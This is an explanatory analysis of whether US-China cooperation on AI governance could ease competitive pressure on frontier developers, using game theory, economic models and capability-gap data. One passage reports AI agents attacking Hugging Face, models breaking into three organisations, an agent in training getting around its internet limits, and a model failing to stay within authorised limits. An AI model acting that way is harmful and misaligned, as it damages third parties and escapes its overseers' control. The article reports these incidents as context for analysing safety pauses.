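# Can US-China cooperation on AI governance reduce competitive pressure on developers?

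## What are competitive pressure and cooperation in this debate?

The companies that build the world's most capable AI models are mostly in the United States and China. Several of their leaders say that AI needs more care than it now gets, but that a company taking much more care alone would fall behind. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said that AI development needs to slow down. Their proposals depended on rivals, and to some extent governments, acting with them (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

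American politicians usually name China as the foreign rival, so one possible remedy is for the two governments to cooperate. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a line of communication for serious AI incidents. Cooperation could go much further, up to a joint halt in development that each side inspects. Whether the governments could reach a given agreement is a separate question from whether it would reduce the pressure on companies. A hotline, for example, is fairly easy to agree on but may not affect a company's decision about when to release a model.

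### The developers and what they build with

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In a Fortune commentary, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the frontier in the United States as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also making models. Gul's list of Chinese companies is longer. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain their own model families, and the food-delivery company Meituan joined them in June 2026. Gul counts companies with competitive models, which is a looser test than being at the frontier, and commentators still disagree about whether China's best models trail America's by weeks or by months.

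All of these companies need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. American limits on chip sales leave Chinese researchers with far less compute, though Gul reports that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

The two industries also release their models differently. American frontier developers mostly keep theirs proprietary and sell access. Chinese companies release many of theirs as open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves, which lets anyone with enough compute run it. This matters for any agreement about releases because a developer can't withdraw a model once others have copied its parameters, as it could by shutting down a service it hosts.

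### Competitive pressure and its three sources

Competitive pressure is what a developer expects to lose to rivals by taking longer or spending more on safety. Suppose a company has finished a model and is deciding whether to test it for three more months. The pressure is roughly the chance that a rival gets ahead in those months, multiplied by what the company would then lose in customers, investors and perhaps staff. The basic case for cooperation is that most of this expected loss would disappear if every rival also had to wait three months.

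Postponing sales for three months would cost a developer money even if it had no rivals, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public (OpenAI has put its plans off beyond 2026). No agreement with China would remove the profit motive, which the Los Angeles Times lists as an obstacle to slowing down alongside competition at home and abroad.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the panel gave it a 16.6% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths, if nobody took further precautions. These ratings are opinions, gathered through repeated anonymous rounds. The survey's definition also combines competition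 among AI developers with competition among "state-like actors", so the score doesn't show which kind worried the panel, the most important distinction for judging an agreement between two governments.

Domestic rivals are one source of competitive pressure on developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to the same customers, and an American company that pauses can lose them to another American company within weeks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) relays the view that the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across cognitive tasks) is between predominantly American companies. Gul describes Chinese developers as competing as fiercely with one another as with anyone overseas.

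Foreign commercial rivals put pressure on developers mainly through lower prices, at least for now. The Los Angeles Times reported in *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) that, in tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, one complex task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A developer whose product costs a hundred times more has to stay clearly better, and a long safety delay shortens the time it has that advantage.

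The remaining source of competitive pressure is governments that want their own country ahead. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Asked in the summer of 2026 about safety controls on American models, President Trump said he did not want restrictions that left the country "second to China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same reasoning in both parties in Congress, that America must not lose and so regulation must not slow its companies down. This affects developers indirectly. If a government will not impose a safety rule on everyone, a company that wants to follow one has to accept the competitive disadvantage alone.

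Companies also feed this pressure. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that OpenAI has opposed some regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. It is less clear that Beijing pushes its developers in the same way. Xi Jinping has made AI leadership a national priority, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

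In practice the three sources overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games simulating AI development in which races arose between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. Races purely between companies arose especially when governments left them broad autonomy and ignored the risks. A simulation is weak evidence of what real executives would do, but the finding suggests that domestic rivalry depends partly on what the home government chooses not to regulate.

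### Forms of cooperation, from loosest to tightest

Talks are the least binding form of cooperation, because officials explain what their country is doing about AI and no company has to do anything. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks this is about the right level of ambition for now. He works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and calls his approach "AI safety in parallel", meaning that each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two keep each other informed. Without that information, he argues, leaders in each country will assume that the other has abandoned caution. If he is right, talks could ease the pressure that comes from governments, though they would do little directly about the pressure from a rival's prices.

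Incident notices require slightly more of governments, which promise to tell each other when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it. Companies still have no direct obligations. But a government can only pass on what it knows, so the arrangement will probably work badly unless developers report incidents to their own governments, voluntarily or because the law requires it. Filing a report is somewhat embarrassing for a developer but takes very little time.

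The next form of cooperation is exchanging testing methods, such as ways to find out whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operator's control. Companies hold much of this knowledge, so they would likely have to share some of it, though none would have to run the tests. Sheehan concedes that knowing how to test for an ability can be close to knowing how to build it. His rule of thumb is that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Better tests might also be quicker, which would slightly reduce how much caution slows developers down.

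A common safety floor is a minimum safety requirement that binds competing developers in both countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention mandatory safety testing and monitoring for dangerous capabilities, without a cap on how capable a model may become. A developer doesn't fall behind its rivals by doing the required work, because they must do it too. If breaking the rules is worse for a company than following them, companies that comply even gain an advantage over those that don't. However, developers still compete above the floor, and a binding floor that they all already meet would change nothing.

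Verified limits on development are the most demanding form of cooperation. A company might have to forgo a training run it could afford, or stop work on more capable models, and let inspectors confirm that it had complied. This is the only form meant to affect the pace of development, though the others may do so incidentally.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also ranks forms of cooperation by feasibility, as the Los Angeles Times summarised in September 2026. He considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, the most feasible. Tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that can develop improved versions of itself would be harder still. Even his most feasible option is a prohibition, whereas Sheehan treats any binding agreement as a bonus.

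### Two games that countries might be playing

Much of the disagreement about cooperation is over which of two simple games describes the countries' situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers below to present the case for racing, which they later reject. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

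| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **United States races** | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing gives the higher payoff in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both held back.

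In an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence has this structure. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A country therefore does better by racing if its rival races, but if its rival holds back, it gets 8 points less by racing than by holding back too. This is because, in their view, even the winner of a race risks war, losing control of its own AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

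In Katzke and Futerman's game, the United States does better by holding back if it is confident enough that China will too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma above it always does better by racing. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, restraint is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better once *p* passes 1/9, about 11%. The threshold is this low because being left behind, worth 0, is only slightly worse than a mutual race, worth 1. Replacing the 0 with −20 raises the threshold to about 72%. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing 2 + 2*p*, so *p* would have to exceed 2, which is impossible for a probability. These figures are illustrations and nobody has measured the real payoffs, but any numbers in the same order would give the same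 contrast.

In an assurance game, an agreement mainly has to make each side confident that the other won't race. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping the agreement, can do this without changing the payoffs. Each side knows that the other would see a violation and start racing too, so neither gains by starting. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the agreement also has to change the payoffs, because a country that is certain of its rival's restraint still gets more by racing. In the table, a penalty worth more than 1 point on a country that races alone would lower its payoff from 4 to below 3. This would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, where verification can provide the necessary confidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that concrete proposals for such penalties are scarce, and they offer severe economic sanctions as a baseline.

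In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that whether governments can avoid a race depends largely on how bad they think losing control of AI would be, compared with the prize for winning. If they rate that danger low, a race is the only stable outcome. If they rate it higher, mutual restraint becomes possible for countries that can trust each other to keep to it.

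Trust between governments matters here as much as the technology, and there is little of it. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), attributed the call to a wish to maintain market dominance. A public promise of restraint does not raise *p* by much if the other side sees it as a commercial trick.

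The players in these games are countries, but companies decide when to release models. An American developer could be in a prisoner's dilemma with an American rival even while the US and China are in an assurance game. Proof that China is holding back would reassure the White House, but Anthropic would not learn from it what OpenAI plans to release next month.

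## How much of the pressure on developers comes from the other country?

Nobody has measured how much of the competitive pressure on American developers comes from China. The evidence suggests that an American developer that delays by a few weeks or months mostly risks falling behind other American developers, because the best Chinese models are about half a year behind. Chinese competition matters more for longer delays. China also matters politically, because American companies and officials cite it as a reason not to regulate AI. Chinese developers are in a different position because American policy limits their access to the chips they need.

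### Competition between American developers

Companies would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, illustrates this with a model of three equal companies in one country. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies compete and 69 months if a common rule sets the same research effort for all of them.

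In the model, each company chooses how much of its compute to use for research into more capable AI. It always uses 5% for safety research, and the rest serves customers. A company that does more capability research finishes earlier, so it profits sooner and has a better chance of winning a prize that represents market leadership. But hurrying also makes a catastrophe more likely, because safety researchers have less time to learn before each more capable model arrives. A catastrophe at one company destroys the prospects of all three.

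Whether a company accepts one more month of delay depends on how much danger the month removes. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A competing company accepts the month only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan uses *N* = 3, *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. The first term is 0.0075 and the second is 0.075, so the threshold is about 0.083. Under a common rule the threshold is *r*, or 0.0025, which is 1/33 as high.

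Most of this difference arises because the companies are competing for the prize. A company that waits alone gives its rivals a head start, whereas a common rule delays everyone equally and leaves their odds of winning unchanged. The rest arises because the companies share the danger. A company that waits for a month bears the whole loss from its delay but reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard.

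| | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no advantage in finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two competing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four competing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

When Gan removes the contest first, the companies behave almost as they would under the common rule, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69-point gap between racing and the rule. But the contest and the problem of shared danger reinforce each other, so the contest's share of the gap depends on which one Gan removes first. If Gan removes the problem of shared danger first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average over both orders is 65%, but it drops to 44%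 in a version where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe.

Many of the model's inputs are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months, the three companies and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose them by judgment. Gan also assumes that competing companies spend half their compute on research, and sets *κ* to match. The model therefore isn't evidence that competition produces an 18-month takeoff.

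The 69-month figure depends on those inputs and on the common rule's goal, which is to maximise the companies' own eventual payoff. That goal leaves out their sales along the way and whatever the public loses by waiting for better AI. A real regulator would probably tolerate less delay. If the rule can add at most 12 months, the period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

The model assumes that research, including safety research, accounts for 55% of compute spending. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts provide a loose check. They show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers, as Gan notes in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Some of that 73% may not be research, but the 55% assumption doesn't look too high.

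In the model, a company also achieves little by slowing down alone. If one company cut its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, a little over a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three companies. Requiring more safety work also helps less than it might seem. If all three spend 25% of their compute on safety, the risk falls to about 54%, but they put the other 75% into research and leave nothing for customers.

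Gan leaves out foreign companies, but the results for two and four companies give a rough idea of what removing one would do. If a Chinese developer were level with three American ones, an agreement that took it out of the contest would lengthen the takeoff period from 14.6 months to 18. If it were level with only two, the period would lengthen from 18 months to 27.7. In both cases, a common rule for the remaining American companies would add far more time. These figures probably overstate China's effect, because its developers aren't level with American ones.

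### How far behind Chinese developers are

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a Tom's Hardware article from late November 2026, cited a similar Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

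The gap between open-weight and proprietary models also suggests how far China is behind, since the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported hacking tests of two Chinese open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best proprietary models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it.

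For most of 2025 AISI measured a gap of six to ten months, so open-weight models seem to be catching up in this area. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the unusually large improvement that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder reported in August that Chinese models have remained behind in the American government's own hacking tests since early 2025.

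The gap between American and Chinese models can look almost closed when it is measured in performance rather than time. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. If the leading score rises by only a few percent in half a year, a country half a year behind will trail by only a few percent.

The measured lags may understate the American lead because they compare public release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis, adds about two months to the lead for this reason.

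Chinese developers also keep up partly by following American ones. They can use distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), adopt methods that others have already shown to work, and buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months later. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation cuts that lead in half.

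ChinaTalk acknowledges that there is little evidence for the distillation estimate. But if the estimate is roughly right, American developers create part of the foreign pressure they face, and Chinese progress would slow somewhat if American progress did. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

For a company considering a three-month delay, the closest rivals are therefore American. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 47. Tom's Hardware reports that almost every other leading Western developer scored between them. If the delay lasted a year, however, a Chinese company that kept working might take the lead. Amodei accepts this limit and proposes that democracies slow development by no more than their lead.

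### Cheap models from China

A rival can take customers with a weaker model if it is good enough and much cheaper. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the evaluation company Vals AI asked seven models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the websites worked fully. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99, Moonshot's Kimi K3 $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max $4.08. In AISI's hacking tests, the cost gap varied widely. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about two and a half times as much as GLM-5.2, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

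Some American customers have already switched to Chinese models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run them on local servers, El Financiero reports. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

American companies compete on price too. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna built the coffee website for $4.35, only slightly more than Alibaba's model. A safety agreement between governments would leave most of this price competition in place, because Chinese models would still be cheap.

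In theory, publishing models could reduce the incentive to race. In Gan's model, if every company published all its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the companies would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Actual open-weight releases are far from this ideal, since companies publish after a delay and keep some of their research private, if they publish at all.

### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

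On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. The company claimed it had trained the model for only $6 million, when American developers were spending tens of millions. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in American history. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

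President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and Amodei cited it as a reason to restrict China's access to chips further. But DeepSeek's R1 model hadn't put China ahead of the US. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, point out that it matched only OpenAI's second-best model. OpenAI had announced a much stronger one, o3, a few weeks before R1's release.

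Goldstein and Salib also think Americans drew the wrong conclusion. If China had caught up, the United States would have become more likely to lose a race, so it should have become more interested in calling the race off. They allow for an exception if each additional bit of lead is worth more than the last, as it might be once AI speeds up its own development. The country in front would then have more reason to race. But they argue that two nearly level countries gain little from small leads, since each can match the other's investment.

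In practice, the response was closer to the reverse of their advice. A Chinese model that was still behind American ones led to calls for American companies to go faster, which suggests that political pressure depends on how Americans perceive China's progress as well as on how much progress China has made.

### The argument that regulation would hand China the lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, shows that companies make this argument as well as politicians. When the White House asked for advice on its AI plan in early 2025, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

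Officials made similar claims. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. In May the House of Representatives voted to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years, but the ban did not become law. Its supporters said the country would otherwise lose the race to China. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

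The companies' submissions are poor evidence of how much they fear Chinese competitors, because the companies were arguing against rules they would have to follow. The submissions are better evidence that citing China helps persuade policymakers in Washington. This argument can also block a rule for all American developers, whether or not the companies believe it.

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security should come first, and asks whether deregulation would serve it. He rejects the three assumptions he thinks the case for deregulation depends on: that a lead gained by going faster would last, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

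Abiri disputes the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He is right that the advantage from any one model is brief. But according to Epoch AI's record, the United States has stayed ahead since 2023 by replacing its leading models before China matched them. Someone who thinks the United States must always be ahead could therefore accept that each lead is short and still want to keep racing.

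Abiri disputes the second assumption, arguing that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty and that good internal controls can speed up development. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, which generally had small effects on competitiveness, so the idea is plausible for AI but not established. A rule that required three months of testing before release would delay release by three months unless companies could test during training.

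He answers the third assumption by arguing that the dangers of unregulated AI aren't limited to the country that falls behind. Criminals and hostile governments can use poorly protected American models for cyberattacks, and later perhaps for biological weapons. In the longer run, a country that hurries may build systems it can't control. This is his strongest point against deregulation, because it holds even if rules slow American companies.

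A larger lead might not make people in Washington more comfortable with regulation. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports that people there told her the United States should get further ahead so that it could then slow down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer. She finds that people cite China's researchers, electricity and data as reasons to expect it to catch up, even while tests keep showing that it is behind.

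She doubts that any of these would let China overtake during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for missing chips. Developers in both countries train on largely the same internet text.

If Qian is right that the fear is mostly psychological, better measurements of how far China is behind won't remove it. An agreement might do more to reduce it, because it could change what American officials believe about China's intentions. But they would have to trust the agreement, and several years of evidence that China is behind haven't reassured them.

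### What developers have done under pressure

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Even the best developer often has only a small lead over its closest American rival, so this condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time.

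Similarly, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

Neither condition depends on the competitor being Chinese. An agreement that kept Chinese developers from cutting corners would remove one possible reason for using these exceptions. But Anthropic could still decline to pause because of OpenAI, and OpenAI could still lower its requirements because of xAI.

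However, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026 without an international agreement. In July, OpenAI found that a group of its AI agents had probably attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. It then suspended some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In August, it said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

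OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. It paused other training and tool use for its most capable models and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters.

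These decisions contradict the claim that a developer can never slow down while its rivals continue, but they are weaker evidence that companies would pause for as long as safety required. Each followed a serious failure, when continuing could have brought further attacks and action from regulators, so stopping may have been in the company's own interest. The summer pauses also lasted weeks, much less than the Chinese lag. Other developers kept going, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the public rankings by late November.

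### Pressure on Chinese developers

Chinese companies have less money than American ones to cover the cost of a delay. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of the six leading Chinese companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and notes that it is hard to make money from models that anyone can download for free. The low prices that worry American developers also limit their Chinese rivals' income. A Chinese company that spent longer on testing could lose customers to any of several domestic competitors.

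Chinese developers are short of compute, largely because of American policy. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot trains its models on rented compute and prefers foreign providers. If it loses all access to them, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

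Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One of the newspaper's sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that defences against distillation would mostly slow updates to existing models, while limits on compute would slow the large training runs behind new ones (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

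Some Chinese companies are more exposed than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips instead. Triolo thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs at close to Western performance.

It isn't clear whether these shortages make Chinese developers more careful. A company waiting for chips could use the time for testing. But safety work that needs compute slows its progress more than it would slow a rival with more chips, and a company that is already behind has a reason to release a model as soon as it is ready. For Chinese developers, then, much of the pressure comes from the United States. An agreement that restored their access to American chips would ease that pressure, but it would also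 help them catch up, which would increase the pressure on American developers.

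## How could an agreement between governments change what a company does?

An agreement between the United States and China would bind the two governments, but companies decide when to train and release models. For the agreement to affect those decisions, each government would have to turn it into domestic rules, the rules would have to bind every serious competitor, and companies would then have to gain less by hurrying. If any of these steps fails, developers will feel much the same pressure as before.

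### Where the chain can break

The governments may agree on too little to change what companies do. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, and expects the most important decisions to come from within each country.

A strong agreement would still need domestic rules behind it, and China is better prepared to write them. Sheehan reports that over the past four years Chinese regulators have built a system of mandatory registration and testing for models, and that they could add a test agreed between the governments. An American president can sign an agreement, but a lasting duty on private companies would normally need an act of Congress. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) saw no sign in June that Congress was about to make developers stop work on dangerous models.

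The rules might then fail to constrain a competitor. A law could exempt a company that turns out to matter, or fail to cover one that trains its models abroad, and regulators could enforce it weakly. Companies that comply would still have to worry about any competitor the rules didn't constrain.

Rules can apply to every developer without reducing the advantage of moving fast. For example, if both countries required developers to publish a safety policy, every company could comply with little effort and continue developing AI just as quickly.

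### Four ways to relieve the pressure

An agreement could weaken the argument that safety rules would give China the lead. The Trump administration has said that international governance of AI would weaken the United States against China, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Several proposals for domestic rules already existed that July. Amodei wanted an agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a body to review models before launch. If China required the same tests of its developers, opponents of such proposals would lose one of their main objections.

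Opponents of AI regulation might have reasons besides China. Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and someone who doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to accept a safety rule, whatever China does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says the China argument has lasted partly because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If that is right, some of them would look for a new argument.

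A shared minimum safety standard works more directly, because no company can gain on its rivals by skipping a test that all of them must run. The standard doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill, but regulators must have a good chance of catching any company that cheats.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubts that companies need much outside encouragement to fix their models. He thinks they already have a strong incentive because customers won't buy a dangerous product, Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports. That may be true of faults that customers notice, but it is less convincing when the victims are other people, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

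Information about the other side's safeguards could reduce the fear that it has none. Sheehan doesn't think this requires trust. American officials can't simply believe Chinese counterparts who say they take a risk seriously, but a detailed conversation often reveals whether someone has thought hard about the risk and how to guard against it. Sharing this information would affect companies only indirectly, if a less fearful government became more willing to regulate or stopped urging its developers to hurry. It could also backfire by confirming officials' fears if they learn that the other country does little testing.

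Limits on development would reduce what a company gains by moving fast. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the limits proposed in Amodei's September essay. If a model reached a certain ability, such as breaking into software at a given success rate, its developer would have to meet agreed safety standards before going further. Developers could also limit their training compute, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei proposed starting with companies in democracies, with inspected global limits as a later and harder step.

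Under such a limit, the first company to reach the checkpoint could still sell its model before anyone else had one as good. But it couldn't use that lead to build a better model while its rivals caught up. In Gan's terms, the prize for winning would shrink. Companies might, however, race to reach the checkpoint, or rush through large training runs before the limit took effect.

### A worked example

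Suppose an American developer delays a release for three months while its rivals carry on. It loses 10 units of profit, 8 to other American companies and 2 to Chinese ones. These numbers are illustrative, but the split fits the evidence that the closest rivals are domestic.

| | American rivals delay | Chinese rivals delay | Developer's loss to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | No | No | 10 |
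| American rule alone | Yes | No | 2 |
| Rule in both countries | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Deal that only China puts into law | No | Yes | 8 |
| Deal that neither country puts into law | No | No | 10 |

A US law removes 80% of the loss without any help from China. An agreement without a US law removes at most 20%, and only if China restricts its own developers while the United States leaves American developers unrestricted. Beijing would be unlikely to do that for long.

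The US government sees these losses differently than a company does. When one American company loses 8 units to another, the country as a whole loses roughly nothing, but it does lose the 2 units that go to China. If a domestic rule makes every American developer lose 2 units, the whole visible loss is a gain for China. This helps explain why Chinese competition can dominate the political argument while making up a small part of the pressure on any one company.

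A deal's largest effect may be to make Congress more likely to pass the domestic rule. Suppose the rule has a 10% chance of passing without a deal and a 50% chance with one. Without a deal, the developer's expected loss from delaying is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.2 units. With a deal that China carries out whether or not Congress passes the rule, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8, or 4 units.

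The deal therefore saves the developer 5.2 units, of which 2 come from delaying Chinese companies and 3.2 from the better chance of an American law. With these losses, the better chance of a law saves more than the delay does whenever a deal raises that chance by more than 25 percentage points. If China acts only when the United States does, almost all of the saving depends on Congress, and a deal that left the chance of a law at 10% would save just 0.2 units.

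Nobody knows how much a deal would change votes in Congress. The example also treats the two losses as independent. If every American company waited, some customers who would have moved to an American rival might choose a Chinese one, so the 2-unit loss could grow. The example counts only losses to rivals, not the sales the developer postpones.

### Is a deal necessary, and would it hold?

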